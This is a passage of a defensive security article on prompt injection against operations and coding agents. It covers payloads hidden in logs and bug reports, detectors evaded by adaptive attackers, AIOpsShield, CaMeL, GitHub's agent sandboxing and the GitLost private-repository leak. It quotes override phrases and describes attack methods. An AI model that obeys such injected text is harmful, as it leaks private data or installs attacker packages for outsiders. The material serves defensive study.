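The record that Azure caught contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". According to Shah, the filters detected the same payloads when the surrounding log format was removed, an effect Shah calls "contextual camouflage". Developers trained the filters mainly on blunt phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and timestamps, service names and error codes make the text around a payload look routine.

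Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google's bug bounty programme. Google replied that such bypasses are out of scope "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

### Why a false repair note looks normal

One of Shah's disguised records cites a made-up procedure number and recommends giving an account broader permissions. Engineers routinely write notes like this, and granting a missing permission is often the right fix for a permissions error.

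The wording therefore doesn't reveal the attack. To recognise it, a detector would have to check whether the company has a procedure with that number, or whether the account should have those permissions. A detector that processes only one line of a log can't check either. A stricter detector would flag more of these notes, but also more genuine ones.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the same argument about attacks in general. It reports that filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

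Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. They added a filter to an agent that reviews security alerts. The filter is a language model told to pass logs that describe a security event and block logs that contain an attacker's instructions. It caught 189 of 200 malicious records (94.5%) and wrongly blocked 1 of 1,000 harmless ones. Without the filter, the same model recognised 50 of the 200 malicious records.

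Some filters can evidently catch malicious text even when it is formatted as log entries. But the text that Koutidis and colleagues put in log entries came from public collections of jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model ignore its safety rules. A request for help with something harmful is out of place in a server log, so a filter that has been told what to look for can spot it. A false repair note, by contrast, describes a fault, and the filter's instructions would probably allow it.

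The full set of checks was also slow, raising the median time per record from 0.3 to 14 seconds on a single Apple computer. Koutidis and colleagues tried using a smaller model to select which records needed the full check. The median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58% of the malicious records.

### Tags, scrubbers and fixed answers

A company can also change how it presents the logs to the model. Pandey and Bhujang compared four set-ups in which GPT-4o mini had to classify log entries, summarise them and recommend a response. The first gave the model plain text with no protection. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a scrubber that replaced suspicious phrases with "[FILTERED]". The fourth used the tags without the scrubber, but allowed only answers from a fixed list.

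| Set-up | Average attack success | Forged administrator's note, when classifying | Forged end-of-log marker, when summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Tags | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Tags and scrubber | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

The averages understate the risk in all four set-ups because half of the attacks were direct orders or text made to look encoded, which rarely worked even on plain text. The forged notes and markers succeeded about half the time on plain text, a third of the time with tags, and just under a quarter of the time with either of the other defences.

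Fixed answers did worse than tags alone against the administrator's note. A fixed list limits what the model can write, but the model still reads the note, which may lead it to pick "benign" from the list. The scrubber's 22% is also higher than the 15% for tags alone, but with 120 malicious entries in each test, the gap could be due to chance.

A model newer than GPT-4o mini might do much better in all four set-ups. But the weakness of tags probably applies to other models too, because tags mark which words came from outside but don't control what the model does with them.

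### Attackers who adapt to the filter

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with payloads that, unlike those discussed so far, were adjusted by trial and error against the filter they had to pass. One automated attacker saw the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, then revised the payload. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. A second automated attacker, which learned by trial and error, got past DataSentinel in every case.

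Many of the successful payloads looked harmless. One was a supposed company policy that anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to delete a certain temporary file. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag text like this without raising many more false alarms. They also tested Spotlighting, which marks part of the text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted passages. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones did so more than 95% of the time.

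An outsider attacking a private company wouldn't normally see a detector's confidence scores. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) told their attacker only how often each payload worked, and not which defence was in use. A language model used the earlier results to guess the type of defence and write a new version of the payload. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked all of the standard attacks, but the adapted ones succeeded 28% of the time.

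Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked best when the user let the text the agent would read determine the action, as in "do what the email says" rather than "pay this bill from my account". An operations agent's usual task, finding and fixing the cause of an alert, is closer to the open-ended request. The experiments covered areas such as banking, travel and coding rather than server faults, so they don't show how large the effect would be for an operations agent.

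Adaptive attacks have not defeated every detector. *PIShield* (2025) describes a detector that examines a language model's internal activity while the model processes the text. Its developers report that it missed few injections even when the attacker had full access to it. Attempts to control the model's answer made the payload easier to detect.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a model that deletes injected instructions and passes on the rest of the text. Attacks that the developers wrote by hand to fool it succeeded less than 1% of the time. But both tools look for instructions, so they may miss a log entry that contains only a false diagnosis.

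Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. An alert can also warn a company that somebody is trying to attack its agent.

### Removing every outsider's words

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built, replaces everything an outsider could have written, without trying to judge whether it is malicious. It therefore replaces an honest customer's username as well as an attacker's payload. This can work for telemetry because programs write most of it in fixed forms and a visitor's words rarely explain why a server failed.

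The first three steps take place before the company puts the agent into service:

1. A crawler and a fuzzer, both borrowed from the researchers' own attack tool, send a unique marker string through every input they can find. The company can add inputs that the crawler missed.
2. A program searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. It also looks for versions with different capitalisation or in base64, a common way of encoding text.
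3. A language model builds a template for each kind of record that contains the marker. The template separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary and gives each varying part a name. Any part that contained the marker counts as untrusted.
4. From then on, whenever the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares the records with its templates and replaces each untrusted part with a label.

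As part of the third step, the program tests the template by replacing the marker with five different strings of random characters, because a real payload won't look like the marker. If the template fails on any of them, the model receives an error message and tries again. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the finished templates. For strictly structured records, such as JSON, an ordinary program can work out the template, and the model only has to name the fields.

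An outsider can't tamper with the templates, because the records used to build them contain only the company's own test data.

For example, during set-up in SocialNet, the test social network, the fuzzer sends a request to unfollow a user named "CANARY", which is the marker. The program logs an error that user CANARY is not registered. In the resulting template, the time, error type, error code and username can vary. Only the username contained the marker, so AIOpsShield leaves the other three unchanged.

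The same process produces a template for failed logins. Suppose an attacker later tries to log in with the false advice about upgrading the web server as the username. SocialNet logs the whole sentence as the name of an unregistered user. But the agent sees only:

User: User#12 is not registered

The attacker also put the advice in the referer header, and AIOpsShield replaces that with "Referrer_url#16". The original entry stays in the log, where an engineer can read it.

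A username always gets the same label, such as User#12, even in later investigations. The agent can therefore tell whether 500 failed logins involved one username or 500 different ones, without reading the usernames themselves. It couldn't do this if AIOpsShield blanked them out instead.

### How well removal worked

AIOpsShield needed 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, compared with 90% before. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) still cites this result as evidence that cleaning telemetry works.

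This is much better than any detector did on the same attacks, but the test was rather favourable to the defence. The same crawler and fuzzer found the inputs for both the attack and the defence, so the attack was unlikely to use an input that the defence had missed. A human attacker might find one, such as a form that appears only after a purchase.

Pasquini and colleagues reply that the defender has the advantage, because a company can read its own source code and an outsider usually can't. That is reasonable when the system is first set up, but any new version of the software may log an outsider's text somewhere new. The company would have to repeat the marker test with each release, much as it reruns its other tests.

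Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether AIOpsShield made the agent less useful. On the 12 routine AIOpsLab tasks, with no attacker, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

A difference of one run could easily be chance, but the test could have missed a real loss. On five of the tasks, the agent failed every time even with the full telemetry, so removing text couldn't have lowered its score. The 12 tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a service set to the wrong network port and a missing database user. Neither fault depends on anything a visitor typed. The result supports using AIOpsShield for faults like these, but it provides little evidence about others.

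Removing text also doesn't stop an attacker from distorting the metrics, for example with a flood of bad requests. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, suggests checking whether metrics, logs and traces agree, but warns that sources can agree and still be wrong. An outsider who actually sends bad requests would leave consistent evidence in all three.

### Gaps in the templates

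AIOpsShield changes only the records that match a template and passes the rest to the agent unchanged. A single missed input or faulty template can therefore let a payload reach the agent.

The marker test could miss text that a program stores first and logs later. For instance, a customer might put a payload in a delivery note that appears in the logs only when a weekly billing job fails. The test could also miss text that a program compresses or otherwise changes, because the search recognises only a few variations of the marker.

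Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that AIOpsShield may not fully clean records that have no regular structure. It may also miss some regular records. For example, the published pattern for the username record accepts any character in a name except a line break. If a program logged a name containing a line break without neutralising it, the record would no longer match, and the payload would apparently reach the agent. The old advice to neutralise line breaks in logged text therefore still matters.

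A stricter system could withhold every record it doesn't recognise. This would close most of these gaps, but it would also hide new kinds of internal error, which the agent may need to see. A company could compromise by sending unfamiliar records to an engineer before the agent reads them.

### When the outsider's words are the evidence

Removal works best when the fault has nothing to do with what outsiders wrote. The less true that is, the less the agent has left to work with:

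| What the agent reads | What remains after removal | Can the agent still do its job? |
|---|---|---|
| A server log about a wrong network port | The service, the port and the error | Yes |
| A server log about a crash that a customer's input caused | The line of code that failed and a label for the input | Sometimes |
| An error report from a visitor's browser | Little beyond the time it arrived | Rarely |
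| A public issue or bug report | The author and the time | No |

Suppose an online shop crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. With AIOpsShield, the agent would learn that the crash happened while the shop was saving the name of User#12. It might guess the cause from the code, but it couldn't see the apostrophe. The shop could have an ordinary program describe the input instead, for example as "8 characters, including an apostrophe". This would give the agent a clue without showing it any text the attacker wrote. The description wouldn't help if the fault depended on the exact text, and somebody would have to decide in advance which details to report.

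How much of a stack trace, the list of function calls that led to a crash, is untrusted depends on where it comes from. On a company's own server, the program writes most of the trace, but the error message attached to it often repeats the input. A template can remove that part. In a report from a visitor's browser, the sender could have invented the entire trace, as Tenet's Agentjacking attack showed, so removing everything the sender controls would leave almost no report.

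A bug report or GitHub issue from an outsider describes the task, so an agent can't do the work if that text is replaced with a placeholder such as "Issue#7 from User#12". AIOpsShield therefore can't protect the triage agents at Cline and OpenAI or the repair agents that Przymus and colleagues fooled with false bug reports. Pasquini and colleagues recognise this limit and note that outside text can't be replaced in many other uses of language models either, such as answering questions about a document.

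Removing untrusted text is also difficult when an agent investigates an attack. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* argues that leaving the attacker's text out of the agent's report "is its own failure", because the text is evidence.

### Marking fields by who wrote them

If the agent has to read outside text, the company can at least keep it separate from text that outsiders didn't write. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes this for cloud storage logs. In these logs, the cloud provider supplies the time, network address, account, operation name and any error code, while the requester supplies the file name and the "user agent", the text that identifies their software.

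Outsiders can influence some of the provider's fields, for example by choosing which operation to request. But they can only choose from a fixed set of operations, so they can't use that field to insert a persuasive sentence about a package source.

Under the proposal, a program would shorten the outsider's fields and neutralise special characters that might confuse the model. It would then put these fields in a separate part of the prompt, with a statement that the contents are data and not instructions. It would also neutralise special characters in the agent's report so that a malicious file name couldn't change how the report looks.

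The researchers haven't built most of this. They propose testing it by planting instructions in file names and user-agent strings, then checking that the text appears in the report, but that the model doesn't act on it and the agent doesn't make any tool calls it shouldn't.

The results for tags and Spotlighting give little reason to expect marking alone to pass such a test. Tags reduced the success rate of the forged end-of-log marker only from 96% to 75%, and adaptive attacks nearly always beat Spotlighting. Marking is weaker than removal because the payload still reaches the model.

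The separation is more dependable when an ordinary program uses it. The researchers built only one part of the proposal, a program that groups related events into a single investigation using only the provider's fields. An attacker can't split their activity into several investigations by changing their user agent with every request, because the program never reads it.

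## What limits the damage when an injection succeeds?

No model or filter stops every injection, so a company also has to limit what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it. An agent that can only label issues can do little harm. Cline's triage agent looked almost as harmless, but it shared a cache with the job that held the publishing tokens. A company therefore has to consider what an agent can reach indirectly as well as the permissions it was given.

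Least privilege applies to time as well as scope. An agent that fixes an error in one repository needs to read that repository until the job ends. It doesn't need access to the company's other repositories, or any access between jobs. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from the security vendor Kiteworks, points out that companies often grant more access than this because setting up broad access once is less work than setting it up for each task.

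### Dangerous combinations of access

Some kinds of access are much more dangerous together than separately. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. His example is an attack on agents that use GitHub's MCP server, in which an issue in a public repository asked the agent to read the introductory files of all the repository owner's projects, including private ones, and publish what it learned.

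An injection can make an agent leak private data if the agent has access to that data, reads outside content, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of leak, but agents in software pipelines often have all three. Isbarov and colleagues note that these agents read outsiders' pull requests, hold a repository token, and can post comments that everyone sees.

The trifecta concerns data theft, whereas many attacks on operations agents are meant to change something. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these in a session. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it, or the company should have some other reliable way to check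 its actions.

The two rules give different answers for an agent that can do damage without sending anything out:

| Agent | Lethal trifecta? | Within the Rule of Two? | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads public issues and private code, and posts public comments | Yes | No | Publish the private code |
| Reads a public website's logs and can downgrade its servers, but can't send data out | No | No | Reopen an old security hole |
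| Reads public issues and can close them, with no private access | No | Yes | Close every genuine bug report |

The last agent follows both rules but can still cause harm. Willison raised this objection to Meta's rule, arguing that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta originally labelled that combination safe and later changed the label to "lower risk".

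Counting properties one agent at a time can also miss a dangerous chain, such as the one between Cline's triage and release jobs. An agent's saved notes can create a similar chain across sessions, since a payload read on Monday can influence a run with more access on Tuesday. A company should apply either rule to the whole group of agents and jobs that share a cache, memory or set of files.

### Separating the reader from the controls

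Another approach is to let an agent read untrusted text but prevent that text from triggering any action with serious consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this.

In one of the patterns, a model with no tools and no secrets reads the outside text and returns an answer in a fixed format. A second model has the tools but never sees the original text. Suppose the first model reads an error report and may return only one of 12 services, one of 40 error types and a line number up to 5,000. It then has 2.4 million possible answers, so each answer can carry about 21 bits of information, less than five random letters. An attacker who completely controls the first model can send the second to the wrong line of code but can't give it the address of a malicious package.

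The protection depends on keeping the format strict. If the designer adds a free-text field called "suggested fix", the attacker can use it to propose a code change.

In a second pattern, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside content. The plan might be to fetch the logs for the failing service, summarise them and post the summary in the engineers' chat. A planted instruction to install a package then has no effect, because the plan includes no installation. The attacker can still falsify the summary, and if the plan includes a step such as "install the recommended version", the attacker can supply the version.

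CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines both patterns and also tracks where each piece of data came from. Applied to the SocialNet attack, in which a planted log message recommended a malicious package source, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees only the company's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the web server's logs, asks a reader which upgrade they call for, and installs that upgrade.
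2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan one step at a time. The reader, a second model without tools, extracts the attacker's package source from the logs.
3. The interpreter records that this value came from the logs, which visitors can write to. The label stays with the value and with anything computed from it.
4. Before the installation, the interpreter checks the company's policy. If the policy says that package sources must come from the company's own list, the interpreter refuses or asks a person.

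Neither model has to recognise the attack, because the interpreter enforces the policy whatever the models write. This is why Debenedetti and colleagues can call the security provable. But the guarantee is limited to what the policy covers. For example, if the attacker recommended an older version of the server from the company's normal package source, this policy would allow it. The company would need a separate rule against downgrades.

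CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks such as paying bills and booking travel, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The loss is fairly small, though CaMeL's models processed nearly three times as much text. CaMeL couldn't do some tasks where a document specifies the action, such as "do what this email asks", because the planner has no access to the email.

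A follow-up paper, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, January 2026), applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for what the agent might find. This design kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models. It was also still vulnerable to what the researchers call branch steering, in which the attacker makes the screen look as though a different branch applies. False telemetry could do the same to an operations agent that plans to restart a server in one case and roll it back in another. The attacker could still choose only among actions that the planner had already included.

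### Why debugging fits these designs poorly

Engineers usually have an agent investigate a fault because they don't know in advance which steps will fix it. A planner that can't read the logs would have to write a branch for every likely cause.

For common faults, a company could give the agent a fixed menu of standard repairs, such as deleting temporary files when a disk is full or restarting a service that has stopped, and send everything else to an engineer. But many companies already automate these repairs with ordinary scripts.

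A patch is harder to fit into a fixed format because it is free text. Tracking where data came from doesn't solve this. If the model reads an untrusted error message and then writes 30 lines of code, the message may have influenced any of them, so the whole patch is labeled "untrusted". Legitimate patches and the attacker's then carry the same label, so a policy that relies on it has to accept or reject both.

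Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a software engineering agent that reads other people's code and documentation. Their safest version converts that material into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, which might limit names to about 30 characters. The agent loses the explanations and examples, which are much of what makes documentation useful. The loss would be greater for a bug report, because the agent needs the explanation to know what to fix.

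A coding agent usually has to be free to read and write inside an isolated environment. The company can control what enters that environment, what the agent can reach from it and what happens to the finished patch.

### How GitHub contains its agents

GitHub's Agentic Workflows take this approach. GitHub previewed them in February 2026 and made them generally available on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the design assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has.

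In an ordinary GitHub workflow, everything runs on one machine with the same level of trust, so a tricked agent with a shell can search configuration files, logs and the memory of other processes for keys. GitHub therefore puts the agent in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, and keeps the keys outside it. When the agent calls its AI model, a separate proxy adds the key to the request. A gateway does the same for MCP tools. A firewall allows connections only to listed addresses.

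The agent still needs compilers and other tools from the machine, so GitHub lets it see the machine's files but makes them read-only and covers selected folders with empty ones. GitHub describes this as a trade-off, since an agent without secrets is safer but coding work needs broad access to tools.

Because the agent has only read access to GitHub by default, its proposed comments and other changes go into a buffer. After the agent finishes, ordinary programs check that the workflow allows each kind of action and that the agent hasn't requested too many. For example, a project might allow at most three pull requests per run. The programs also remove secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. A separate AI-based scan looks for malicious output, and in GitHub's published example, the job that runs this scan has no permissions. Another job, which has permission to write to issues,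 posts the comment only after these steps.

GitHub also records the agent's network connections, model requests and tool calls at each boundary, so that engineers can reconstruct an attack afterward.

These are good defaults, but a project can weaken them. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. A team that adds its own publishing job has to secure that job itself.

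### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Sasi Levi of Noma Security published GitLost, an attack in which a public issue led one of these workflows to reveal the contents of a private repository. Levi had set up both repositories for the test. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then read the issue and posted a reply.

The test issue looked like a list of follow-up questions from a sales executive. It mentioned the colour of the login page, asked about a file in the public repository, and then asked about the same file in the private one. The agent published the private file by answering every question. That file had only a couple of lines, but the same method could have exposed any other file the agent could read.

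Levi tried several versions before finding one that worked, and attributes the success to starting the last question with "Additionally", which seemed to make the model treat the question as part of its task. Press coverage emphasized this word, but the published demonstration is weak evidence that the word mattered, because it shows a single success and gives no count of attempts with and without the word.

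The workflow file that Levi published gives the agent read-only access to the repository where the workflow runs and allows one kind of output, a comment. But Levi had also given the agent's GitHub tools a separately created personal access token that could read other repositories, including the private one. That access made the leak possible even though it was also read-only, so knowing that an agent's access is read-only is not enough to judge how much harm it can do.

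The output checks didn't stop the leak because the workflow was supposed to produce a comment. A check that removes passwords and tokens will not remove ordinary text copied from a private file. No check compared the comment with the repositories that the agent had read.

Several developers argued on Levi's test issue that this wasn't a vulnerability in GitHub. Levi had created a broad token and given it to an agent that answered strangers, against GitHub's advice to give access to as few repositories as possible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also calls the workflow misconfigured. They are right about the cause, but a company might easily make the same mistake, because an agent is more helpful when it can look things up in related repositories, and one token for all of them is convenient. It is unknown how many companies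 have combined such a token with a public trigger.

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. GitHub released no code fix at the time and didn't answer The Register's questions. Levi had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it as of early July. Kiteworks' newsletter claims GitHub updated its documentation afterwards. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed criminal use of the attack as of September.

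GitHub Next has described a control that could stop this kind of leak. It gives the agent and every resource a secrecy label, which is a set of tags for the private sources involved. The agent may write to a destination only if the destination's label includes every tag in the agent's own:

agent's tags ⊆ destination's tags

An agent allowed to read the private repository would have the tag {private repository}. A public issue has no tags, so the system would block the agent from commenting on it, however the attacker worded the request. GitHub Next says its software tracks these tags but doesn't yet enforce them, and acknowledges that its existing filter, which ranks content by its author, can't prevent leaks between repositories.

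Enforcing the tag would also block harmless actions. It applies to the whole agent, so the agent couldn't post even a "thank you" on a public issue. CaMeL's labels on individual values would allow that comment, but they require the planner to work without seeing untrusted text. For now, the simplest solution is to give any agent that answers the public a token that works on only one repository.

### Redesigning an agent that patches production errors

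In the earlier example, an online shop's agent investigates production errors and writes patches. Suppose it runs on the shop's build machine with a developer's token, the key for its AI model and full internet access, and its patches go live as soon as the tests pass. Trigger rules can reduce the number of malicious errors that reach the agent, but suppose one gets through and gives the attacker control of everything the agent does.

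The shop first replaces the developer's token with one that can only read the shop's main repository and expires when the job ends. The attacker can no longer change code directly or read other projects. They can still read everything in that repository, including any password a developer left in the current code or an earlier version. The shop should therefore search the repository's history for secrets and replace any it finds.

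Next, the shop moves the remaining secrets out of the agent's environment. Hiding them from the shell isn't enough, because other tools may still be able to read them, as Microsoft found with Claude's file-reading tool. The shop instead uses a proxy like GitHub's, which holds the model's key on another machine or in another container. An attacker can't steal the key but can still make the agent send expensive requests while the job runs, so the proxy needs a spending limit.

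The shop also blocks all network connections except those to the proxy and to a copy of the repository. This would stop Agentjacking, but it also prevents the agent from looking up documentation or downloading libraries, so the shop has to install in advance whatever the tests need. Allowing access to a package registry would be more convenient, but an attacker could hide data in the names of the packages the agent requests. Even an internal copy of the registry can leak data this way if it forwards unknown names to the public one.

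The shop then gives the agent a fresh machine for every run and deletes it afterwards. The release job runs on other machines and builds everything from the approved code, without restoring any cache that the agent's job could write to. An attacker can put malicious files on the temporary machine, but no later job will use them. Builds are slower because the release job has to fetch or compile some components again.

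The only thing that leaves the temporary machine is a patch. A separate job, which doesn't run any of the patch's code, checks it and opens one pull request. An ordinary program can enforce rules such as these:

- The patch changes no more than 200 lines.
- It doesn't touch workflow files, dependency lists, deployment settings or instructions for AI agents.
- Its description contains only text and a link to a saved copy of what the agent read.

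The attacker can still put a subtle vulnerability in ordinary code, and the agent can explain it convincingly. These checks won't catch that, and human reviewers can't be relied on to catch it either. The rules do give the reviewer less to read and send some of the most dangerous changes to an engineer. They also prevent the agent from submitting genuine fixes that need a new library or a changed setting.

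The pull request can also leak data. The attacker could have the agent copy a password from the repository's history into a code comment. Only people who already have access would see it in a private repository, but a public pull request could publish anything the agent had read, so the agent's machine must not hold private data such as customer records. The tests that run on the patch need the same restrictions as the agent, because the attacker may have written part of the code they execute.

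### Releasing the patch in stages

If a reviewer approves the patch, the shop first releases it to 1% of visitors and compares their error rate with everyone else's. Suppose the shop has 50,000 visits an hour, and 0.2% normally fail. In the first hour, about 500 visits use the new version, and about one of them would normally fail. If the patch breaks 5% of visits, about 25 will fail instead, and the shop can restore the previous version before the other 99% of visitors get the patch.

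A staged release works well against a bad repair, whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake caused it, but does much less against a hidden vulnerability. Ordinary visitors would never send the special string that triggers a flaw like SWExploit's, so the error rate would stay normal and the attacker could wait until the release reached everyone.

Automatic rollback also gives outsiders a new way to influence the system, because it is a change made in response to telemetry. If the new version fixes a security hole, an attacker could send bad requests until the errors trigger a rollback to the vulnerable version. Comparing the two versions over the same period helps, since bad requests sent at random would cause errors in both. But an attacker who can tell which version they are using, perhaps from a cookie, could send bad requests only to the new one. The shop should therefore require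 an engineer's approval before rolling back a security fix, even though this could leave a broken release running for longer.

Restoring the old code also doesn't undo everything the new code did. It won't recover stolen customer data or recall emails already sent, and if the patch changed the database, the old version may not work with it. The shop can avoid the database problem by not letting the agent change the database's structure. To limit the other harms, it needs to restrict what the patched program can access. For example, the page that displays product reviews doesn't need access to payment records.
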